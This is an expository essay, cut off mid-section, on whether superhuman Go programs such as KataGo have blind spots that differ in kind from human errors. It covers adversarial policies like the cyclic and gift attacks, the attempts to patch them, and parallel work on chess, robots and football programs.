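# Do the blind spots of superhuman game programs differ in kind from the errors of human experts?

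## The question and the ideas it needs

Go is a board game for two players, and computers have played it better than any human for about ten years. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie three to nil in 2017. Programs have improved since. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played the freely available program KataGo. He started with two extra stones on the board and had much more time to think because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. Shin won the match with this help, two games to one, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. A program this strong is a superhuman agent, meaning that it beats the best human players in ordinary play but does not necessarily play perfectly.

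KataGo nevertheless loses regularly to an opponent that a beginner can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to defeat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best humans. One of the researchers, a Go novice, then beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. After more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, the adversary was ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. People have since learned to do something similar themselves. In August 2026, Ke Jie said that the way to beat the best programs is to play as if clueless (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

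Human experts also make systematic errors. Psychologists have provoked some in strong players in the laboratory, and data analysts have counted others in large collections of games. The question is whether these errors differ from the programs' blind spots in kind, in degree, or only in how hard people have looked for them. Answering it requires a little knowledge of Go and of how the programs choose their moves, as well as several definitions.

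### The game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Once placed, stones do not move, and they leave the board only by capture. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. Under the rules Wang and colleagues used, each side scores one point at the end of the game for every stone it has on the board and for every empty intersection that only its own stones surround.

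Suppose White has one stone at D4 (fourth column, fourth line) and Black has stones at C4, E4 and D5. The white stone has one liberty left, D3, and Black threatens to capture it by playing there. If White plays D3 first, the two white stones form one group with three liberties: C3, E3 and D2. Black must now fill all three points to capture the group, and can do so if White plays elsewhere in the meantime.

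An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. To capture a white group with only one eye, Black must fill every liberty outside the group before playing the last stone inside the eye. A group with two separate eyes always has a liberty left, so the opponent can never capture it. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it can no longer escape capture. The same rules apply to a group that forms a closed ring. It has liberties inside and outside, and an opponent who fills them all captures it. In the cyclic attack, the most successful strategy against KataGo, the attacker leads the program to build such a ring and then captures it.

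Handicap stones are stones that the weaker player has on the board before ordinary play starts. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) estimates that two of them were worth a lead of about 17 points in Shin's match. Wang and colleagues reckon that a human professional with nine would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### How a self-play program chooses a move

KataGo learned Go by self-play, that is, from games against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and has two branches that matter here, called the policy network and the value network. The policy network gives each possible move a probability of being the one to play, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from the position. Neither branch searches through future moves.

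Looking ahead is the job of a separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a branching record of possible continuations and adds one position to it at a time. To decide where to add the next one, the search walks down the branches from the current position. Whenever it is the program's own turn, the search follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

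V is the average value estimate over the positions already examined beyond that move, and P is the probability that the policy network gave the move. N is the number of positions in the record from the present point onward, n is the number beyond that move, and α is a constant that sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search uses a mirrored rule to look for the move that is worst for the program. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most examined positions beyond it. The number of positions the program examines before each move is called its number of visits.

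For example, suppose α is 1 and there are two moves, A with a policy probability of 0.999 and B with 0.001. Positions after A have an average value of 0.95, and the search has visited B once, with a value of 0.92. The search then doesn't return to B until it has examined about 7,000 positions. A good move can therefore go unexamined for a long time if the policy network gives it a very low probability. When the search does reach the move, it still relies on the value network to evaluate the positions that follow. If the network's estimates are wrong for a whole class of positions, further visits mostly average the same error until the search is deep enough to reach the capture itself.

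During training, the program plays against itself using search. The policy network learns to reproduce the moves the search chose, and the value network learns to predict who won. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked played at the level of a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it searched with more than 128 visits a move.

Self-play also gave good reason to expect that such a program would be hard to trick. An idealized form of it provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and self-play in practice tends to find and remove the easy exploits. But the program has only itself for an opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this may discourage exploration, leaving the network with a way of assessing groups that works well against its own style of play but fails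 badly on rings. The paper presents this as the most likely remaining explanation after ruling out one about the network's design, but does not demonstrate it.

### Attacks by legal moves

An adversarial policy is a way of playing, using only legal moves, that beats one particular opponent by provoking its errors, without being strong in general. The program under attack is the victim, and the program or person that has trained to beat it is the adversary. The restriction to legal moves excludes attacks like that of Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play poorly at low visits by adding two specially chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves could just as well make the opponent resign.

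The adversary has gray-box access, which means it can query the victim's network on any position and see the outputs, but it cannot see the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. The victim also stays unchanged while the adversary practises. These assumptions are realistic for Go software because anyone who can run a copy of a program can practise against it under these conditions, but no one can do so against a human champion.

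The adversary program beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the adversary's wins over KataGo can't be explained by it simply being better at Go. Some theorists had argued that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, so a loop that includes a superhuman program came as a surprise.

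Every Go player makes errors, since nobody can compute perfect play. A blind spot is a class of situations in which an otherwise strong player errs repeatedly and predictably. Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed player, beyond what perfect play would concede. It cannot be calculated for a game with roughly 10¹⁷² positions, but each successful adversary gives a lower bound on it.

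### Two senses of "world model"

Much of the argument over whether KataGo "understands" Go depends on the term "world model". A world model is an internal representation of how a domain works that supports correct predictions in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. This definition doesn't specify what the predictions must be about.

They may be predictions of how positions change, meaning which moves are legal and what each does to the board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use this sense in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*. They trained 24 networks to continue chess games written as lists of moves. Six learned from the game records alone, while the other 18 were also given the full set of legal moves, the true position of the pieces, or both during training. They called a network sound if its next move is legal after every legal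 sequence of moves, and found that none of the 24 was sound.

Or they may be predictions of what a position is worth: who is winning, and which groups will live. A program can easily have one kind of knowledge without the other. Balogh and Jelasity note that standard training on good games gives a network no way to tell an illegal move from a merely bad one. In KataGo, by contrast, ordinary program code supplies the legal moves and carries out the captures, but the network has to learn judgement through training. I would not call the border between rules and judgement sharp, even in Go, because the number of liberties a ring has left follows from the rules, yet the network must work it out before it can judge whether the ring will survive.

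A brittle representation tracks the right thing in common situations and fails in unusual ones. A chess network would have a brittle representation of the rules if it followed the pieces correctly through normal games but lost track of one in a bizarre game. A value network would have a brittle form of judgement if it responded to whether a group can live, for almost every shape of group, but went wrong on rings. Alternatively, the network may contain nothing that tracks the life of groups, and get familiar positions right from surface patterns that usually accompany safety. Strong play in ordinary games doesn't show which is true. Tseng and colleagues favour a gap, writing that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". They infer this largely from how the programs lose, but a network that registered the shape and misused the information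 could lose in the same way.

### Five tests

"Different in kind" could mean almost anything until someone says what evidence would count for it. Five questions give it content, and all of them apply to people as well as to programs:

- Would a weaker player avoid the error?
- Does more thinking remove it?
- Can anyone show that the player has the missing knowledge?
- Does correcting one case correct its relatives?
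- How much effort went into finding the failure?

Until late in one game that an expert on Wang's team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring with simple moves that a person with a few months of Go might have found. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit, and KataGo does not meet that standard. But it is not unusual for a weaker player to find a better move than a stronger one. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired a chess network that imitates human play with one that learned by self-play, and let a selector choose between their moves by simulating the rest of the game against the actual opponent. Alone, two networks of similar strength scored 0.40 and 0.35 (a win counts one, a draw half). Together they scored 0.80, and considerable gains remained even when the self-play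 network was much stronger. So the informative case is a whole class of positions that weaker players nearly always get right and the stronger player nearly always gets wrong.

More thinking time should fix errors caused by haste. The adversary built by Wang and colleagues won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. More thinking therefore reduces the weakness but does not remove it. People can also get stuck, as in the Einstellung effect, where a familiar solution that comes to mind first blocks a better one.

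A player may also have the knowledge and fail to apply it. A person can often show this by naming the right move afterwards or solving the same problem in another setting. To check for it in a program, researchers have to alter positions and look inside the network. In one pair of boards, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone to break a ring. The best next moves stayed the same and the score stayed within a point, but many versions of KataGo gave the two boards very different evaluations. The estimate evidently depended on the ring. This comparison does not show whether the network also held correct information about the group that it did not use.

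Someone who understands why a move failed should recognise the same danger in a new shape. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo for nine rounds against successive adversaries, whose rings varied in size, location and the stones inside them. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over smoothly to another. Human experts may not always do better, since they can also fail to apply a lesson from one lost game to other games.

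The effort spent searching for failures is the easiest of the five to forget. The adversary behind the cyclic attack played about a million training games, and its training used 14% as much computing as KataGo's had. Before that, enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. The chess networks of Balogh and Jelasity show how much a measured failure rate depends on the search for failures. The same network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the network rated most likely, in 67% when the opponent moved at random, and in 97% when the opponent picked moves to provoke an illegal reply.

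There are three competing answers. If the failures differ in kind, programs lack something that anyone who has properly learned the game has, and their errors should persist through thought and correction in a way that human errors do not. If the failures differ in degree, both people and programs rely on learned shortcuts that work in familiar positions, but the programs' shortcuts fail more completely when they do fail. If the failures are not yet comparable, the records of their errors mostly reflect very unequal searches for errors, because no one has ever played a million games against a human expert who could not learn from the games.

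## Training programs to beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest evidence that superhuman Go programs have blind spots comes from opponents trained to find them. Wang and colleagues trained such opponents against a frozen copy of the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which newer versions have since replaced. They found two attacks: a passing trick that stops working once KataGo searches even a little, and the cyclic attack, which works even when KataGo searches very deeply.

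### How the adversary learned

The adversary trained with KataGo's own procedure, except that it played against the frozen victim instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its value network learned to predict the winner of games against this particular victim, taking the victim's errors into account.

In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own policy network. That would have misled the adversary, so Wang and colleagues changed the search. It still followed the formula given earlier on the adversary's turns, but on the victim's turns it picked a reply at random, using the probabilities from the victim's policy network.

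Suppose the adversary's search reaches a move that sets a trap. The victim's policy network assigns 95% probability to a reply that loses the game and 5% to the only reply that defeats the trap. An ordinary search looks for the victim's best reply, so it soon concentrates on the good defence and abandons the trap. The modified search follows the losing reply about 95% of the time, so it rates the trap very highly.

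These predictions are exact when KataGo plays without search, but they underestimate its strength when it searches. The researchers also wrote a version that runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns. This version predicts more accurately but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they used it only in some tests.

The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with the victim's 40, and it started from random values. An untrained network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, which makes it hard to learn how to win. So the researchers first trained it against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo, whose developers publish its whole training history. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version.

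### The passing trick

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary surrounded one corner of the board and left scattered stones in areas that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the rules of these matches, an area scores only if no enemy stone stands in it, so KataGo needed to capture the stones before passing. It passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary's corner was enough to win.

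KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. It won the other three. After its last move before the end of the game, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points. But KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted these results almost perfectly, so a network of this type can learn to evaluate such positions if it trains on them.

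Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that this is not how players normally settle a game, and that KataGo wins these games by any realistic judgement. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained under these rules, and that its network receives the rules in force as an input. They had also switched off the optional settings that make the program pass as a person would. KataGo therefore failed at the task it had trained for. But human players would also have considered the scattered stones dead, so the passing trick is poor evidence of how well KataGo judges groups.

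The trick also stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. Without search, a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training even lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a hand-written rule that forbids it from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits.

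The patch created a small weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so the right choice is to pass. Patched KataGo could not pass, so it played and lost the stones. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random values, learned to set up these positions. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

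### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated the training against patched KataGo. This time they started with a very early network as the victim, worked up to the 2022 network, and then gave that network more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

Training exposed several kinds of error in KataGo, but only the cyclic attack, which targets rings, still worked when KataGo looked ahead. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. KataGo would often fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and then lose both. This attack won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings, and near the end of training, at around 500 million steps, it learned to set traps deep enough to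 beat strong search.

The Go expert on the team analysed one typical game in detail. Patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move, and the adversary played White. White opened so badly that KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began to build a small group that any experienced player would call dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edges, which left the centre to Black.

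At move 74, White started to use its dead stones. Over more than 100 moves, it slowly surrounded a Black group in the top left that formed a closed ring, so that White had stones both inside and outside the ring. One straightforward move would still have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin, but KataGo, playing Black, didn't play it. White's move 189 made escape impossible, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

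In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings wildly for a while before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates for the same games change much more slowly and are less extreme.

This confidence probably contributes to the defeat. If KataGo rates every continuation as a certain win, a move that saves the ring scores no better in the search than one that doesn't, so KataGo may not play it.

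### Win rates and deeper search

The table shows how the final cyclic adversary did against KataGo and two other programs. The adversary used only 600 visits per move against KataGo.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo, patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
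| KataGo, original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo, original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

The researchers estimate that every victim in the table that used search was superhuman. For KataGo, they base the estimate on a chain of matches between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. This assumes that results are transitive, and the adversary is itself an exception. But at 512 visits the estimate already places KataGo more than 600 rating points above the best human, which under the usual formula means winning about 97% of games. The estimate would have to be badly wrong for KataGo not to be superhuman.

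The results at one million and ten million visits are less precise because each match had only 50 games. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%. The intervals overlap, so these two matches alone can't show that the extra search helped. The evidence that it did is the overall decline in the win rate from 100% without search.

The win rates also understate how often the adversary reached a winning position against KataGo. It lost nine of its 50 games at a million visits, but in five of those it was winning before it made a mistake. Its search had predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't look ahead. When the researchers gave it the predictions that take more computation, it found the right move in all five positions.

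The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost to patched KataGo at 1,600 visits. In every game, a ring or a ring with one stone missing had formed. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or one move later, but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but its moves also made sense as ordinary ways to finish a won game. KataGo's wins are therefore not good evidence that it had detected the threat. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary may also sometimes misevaluate rings.

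When the attack fails, the adversary usually loses heavily because it has given up most of the board to build the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation where several members of the team worked, includes eight games at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

Whether deeper search corrects KataGo's mistakes depends on the adversary. The expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an older version of the adversary, which had never trained against more than 256 visits. In each game he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. He then did the same for five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits. Given a billion visits for the decisive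 move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

The later adversary learned to set up captures that KataGo had to search further ahead to find. In 25 games against low-search victims, the ring was captured an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Each additional move multiplies the number of possible continuations.

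Training the cyclic adversary took as much computing as one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, does in about six years. That is the 14% of KataGo's computing mentioned earlier, and the true share may be smaller because the figure for KataGo is a minimum. But a version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing already won 94% of its games against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary remained a bad player. The novice on the team beat both the cyclic and the passing adversary, each by more than 250 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. These games are an imperfect test because the adversaries were predicting KataGo's replies while playing a person, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have changed the results.

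### Other Go programs

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are freely available Go programs that also learned by self-play. The cyclic adversary had never played either program before, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Even the best humans almost never beat these programs at these settings.

The low win rates probably reflect the adversary's poor preparation for these programs rather than a better judgment of rings than KataGo's. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves, so its opponents kept replying in ways it had not planned for. People who learned the cyclic attack have since beaten both programs with it. The weakness therefore seems common to several programs, though the adversary's skill at provoking it is fairly specific to KataGo.

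The attack did not even work well against every version of KataGo. The adversary that beat the 2022 network also did well against the network from a quarter of the way through training, but badly against a very early and much weaker one. Something similar happened with the earlier attack on large groups, and the expert offered an explanation for that case. The early network seemed to play many defensive moves when ahead, whether or not it needed them, and some happened to save the threatened group. Human beginners do the same. A weaker player can therefore avoid an error without understanding it, which complicates the test of whether a weaker player would have done better.

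At about the same time, Timbers et al. (2022) set out to estimate exploitability in *Approximate Exploitability*. Earlier methods for computer poker relied on knowledge of the game, so Timbers et al. instead trained a program, using search and learning together, to find the best response to one fixed opponent. One of their targets was a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Wang and colleagues report that the trained program won 90% of its Go games against the replica when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

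It is unclear whether that victim was superhuman. The replica is proprietary and had not played people or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. Their estimates ranged from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly better than Lee Sedol. Still, a second team had used a similar method to beat a separately trained program, so the result for KataGo is not unique to that program.

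### Altered boards

Lan and colleagues looked for positions that a program misplays, without asking how a game could reach them. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside one player's territory. They used KataGo at 800 visits to check that each addition changed the winning chances by no more than ten percentage points. The attack succeeded if the tested program's estimate of its winning chances was then wrong by at least 50 points, or if it chose a move that lowered those chances by at least that much.

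Without search, KataGo's network failed in nearly every game the researchers tried. They also tested KataGo with search on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. At 50 visits, they could make KataGo misjudge who was winning in 11 games and choose a losing move in 13. At 25 visits, they could do so in 17 and 19 games, respectively. Both settings use fewer than the 128 visits mentioned earlier, so KataGo was very strong in these tests but perhaps not superhuman.

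Three amateurs, the strongest ranked 5 dan, checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They recognised all of the program's new moves as game-losing errors when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had played with search. However, they saw the original board and the original good move next to the bad one, and confirming an error this way is easier than finding the right move in a game.

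Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, both because no opponent could force them and because of the move history they create. KataGo's network takes in recent moves as well as the stones on the board. The added stones appear as moves just played, so KataGo seems to have just wasted a turn.

Lan and colleagues' own results support this objection. They found that many attacks on the program's choice of move worked because it relied too heavily on the last move played. In one example, KataGo's network found the right move again when the record listed an earlier, genuine move as the latest. When they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the same moves, the success rate of attacks with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. But attacks with two added stones still succeeded in 89% of games, so the misleading history accounts for only part of the problem.

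Wang and colleagues also describe a board that a team member built by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting two columns as soon as White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Like Lan and colleagues' boards, this position would never arise in a real game. The result shows that KataGo can fail to carry out a plan that a person could state in one sentence, even on a board with no ring to misjudge.

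### Robots and football players

The method of training an adversary against a frozen victim comes from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used programs that had learned by self-play to control humanoid bodies in simple contests. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over.

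The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by giving it the same fixed reading throughout. The runner now beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. So the adversary had been winning almost entirely through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner.

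This experiment identifies the cause of the failure more directly than the Go matches do, because nobody can hide the ring from KataGo without otherwise changing the game. But Wang and colleagues describe the victims as below human level, so the failures could have been due to poor skill. They tried the method on KataGo because of this doubt.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, automated the search for situations that TiZero handles badly in an eleven-a-side football video game. TiZero was the strongest program for this game at the time and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. The search grouped situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball was in. It repeatedly made small changes to the positions of the players and the ball, and kept the situations in which TiZero did worst compared with a reference program. The reference programs were 48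 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots.

In about 90% of the situations the search kept, the nominally weaker reference program did better than TiZero from the same starting position. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and in one case it shot into its own goal. Some of these cases may be partly due to luck, because the game has random elements and the search kept whatever scored worst over four attempts. Samvelyan gives no comparison with human players, so we can't treat TiZero as superhuman here.

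In the football experiment's control, Samvelyan placed the players and the ball at random, and TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference programs. Its errors became common only when a search selected the situations.

### How often the errors arise unprovoked

The same question is harder to answer for KataGo. Rings are very uncommon in ordinary games, and Wang and colleagues list them among the known failures of Go programs, although nobody had known that an opponent could produce them at will. KataGo still had the weakness after training that included about 57 million games against itself. This fits the suggestion that self-play explores too little, but the experiments did not count how often KataGo meets a ring in normal play and misjudges it.

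None of the success rates can substitute for that number. The adversary won 97% of its games after a million games of practice at provoking one error. Lan and colleagues had about 600,000 altered positions to choose from for each recorded game, and they counted the whole game as a success if they succeeded in just one. A program could therefore fail in 58% of games and still play well in almost every altered position.

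A winning adversary proves that a program has a weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it has none, because the adversary may just have needed more training or a different starting point. After the patch, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the best attack then known, yet it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, which nobody on the team had thought of.

This also limits the comparison with people. Wang and colleagues write that KataGo fails in ways "quite different from human-like mistakes", and their expert's analysis makes that convincing for rings. But the adversary that the novice beat was trained on KataGo's errors, not his. His wins show that he doesn't share KataGo's blind spot for rings, but they don't show whether he has blind spots of his own.

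## Attempts to remove the weakness

An attacker can test a repaired version of KataGo with a slightly different ring, which shows whether correcting one case also corrects similar ones.

Human players have a simple defense against most versions of the cyclic attack. The attacker keeps a group of its own inside the ring, usually with few liberties, and the defender can save the ring by capturing that group first. Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur could defend correctly against their attacks virtually every time. They did not test this on amateurs, but the claim is credible because the moves are simple.

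A fair test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which is a new attack trained against the system after the defence is in place. The adaptive attacks on KataGo use the training method described in the previous section.

### Practice on hand-made rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began the first repair in December 2022 by having the program start 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo played these games out as usual, so its network could learn who really wins such positions. When Go players online found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share of games started this way rose to a few tenths of a percent.

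By May 2023, the repaired KataGo network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search, according to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*. FAR AI then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps against the repaired network. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. The attack was still cyclic, but the ring of stones now formed in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

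The first result shows that KataGo's network can learn to judge at least some rings correctly. The second makes it unlikely that the network had learned a general rule about rings, since a person would defend a ring in much the same way if it were moved along the board.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. They estimate that it had received 3.3 times as much ring training as the May network. A retrained ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, the retrained one built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary could exploit only a narrow one. If so, KataGo had learned to handle many, but not all, of the rings it had not trained on.

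In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report a higher win rate of 92% for the retrained attack but don't give the number of visits. The closest figure in their detailed results is 91%, listed for the same adversary alongside the 65% at 4,096 visits. The 92% therefore probably refers to a setting with less search, and it overstates how often the attack beats KataGo at high search.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to the training. By May, the same adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from the 2023 adversary, and the extra training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 chip, compared with an estimated 41,511 days for KataGo itself. The new adversary's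 win rate was still rising when they stopped training it.

This adversary also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the adversary trained against that network did. The large-ring weakness therefore predated the latest repair, and the earlier attack had missed it.

The adversaries' win rates of 47%, 65% and 75% at 4,096 visits show that practice on known rings had not protected KataGo from new ones. They do not establish that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries had different amounts and kinds of training.

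### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that does not use a ring. It relies on the superko rule, which prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

The adversary starts with a group that should be dead. KataGo has a single stone next to it and needlessly adds a second, and the adversary captures both. The rule forbids KataGo from taking back the capturing stone, because that would return the board to its state before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, so its group lives.

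FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes one of KataGo's games move by move. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. At move 344 it made a damaging gift to its opponent but still appeared to be ahead. At move 366 it made the same mistake on another side of the board and lost the game as a result.

The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The attack becomes much less effective above about 1,000 visits, probably because a search only a few moves deep is enough to reveal the problem.

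KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even if the rule had not applied. KataGo therefore has blind spots beyond rings, and supplying the relevant rule as an input did not ensure that the network used it properly. Wu found that older networks misjudged these positions too, which suggests that the ring training did not cause the problem.

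Wu added gift positions to the training in February 2024, and the gift adversary then lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. This repair may be more complete than the one for rings, but the test used the old adversary, and Tseng and colleagues did not report training a new one against the repaired network.

### How many kinds of ring there are

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu says that adding examples by hand "mostly works okay". KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many kinds of ring to cover.

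A fight over a ring is usually a capturing race, in which each side tries to fill the other group's liberties first. The winner depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, and how large their eyes are. It can also depend on a ko, a place where the players could keep recapturing single stones if the rules allowed it. Sometimes three or four groups are involved. These factors combine in so many ways that Wu thinks a network that handles most large rings will still lose to some.

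This need not conflict with the claim that people find the attacks easy. A person who sees that the inside group has few liberties can capture it without studying every type of capturing race, but a network that has learned from particular combinations may not generalize to the same position. Wu says that people can often understand the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need many examples of each variation.

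The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because people can receive an explanation in words while KataGo learns only from games. KataGo also had little practice with rings. It starts about 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions of various kinds, and even a few tenths of a percent starting from positions with rings would be a small share of those.

Special training worked better for the "flying dagger", a notoriously difficult corner opening that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Wu's team largely corrected this by adding positions from the opening to KataGo's training. But rings cover a much wider range of positions, so the same method may not be enough for them.

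### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence that Tseng and colleagues tested gave KataGo much more practice against rings. They began with KataGo's 2022 network and the original adversary, then trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

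Each victim quickly learned to beat its current adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier adversaries. But the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries were otherwise very weak players. In the ninth round, the victim's win rate stayed at about 97% throughout training.

The adversaries kept finding new forms of the ring. The first built a small living group inside the ring, and the second built a very large one. The fourth, fifth and sixth drew KataGo into territory they had already claimed, where KataGo then formed the ring. The seventh and eighth used kos inside the ring, and the ninth put a small diamond of stones inside a square of stones.

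No victim trained against the ninth adversary. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against victims using up to 512 visits. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the official December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. The two networks therefore shared a weakness despite very different ring training.

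As a separate check, the researchers trained two more adversaries directly against the final victim, skipping the intermediate ones. The first started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, but it still developed a ring attack.

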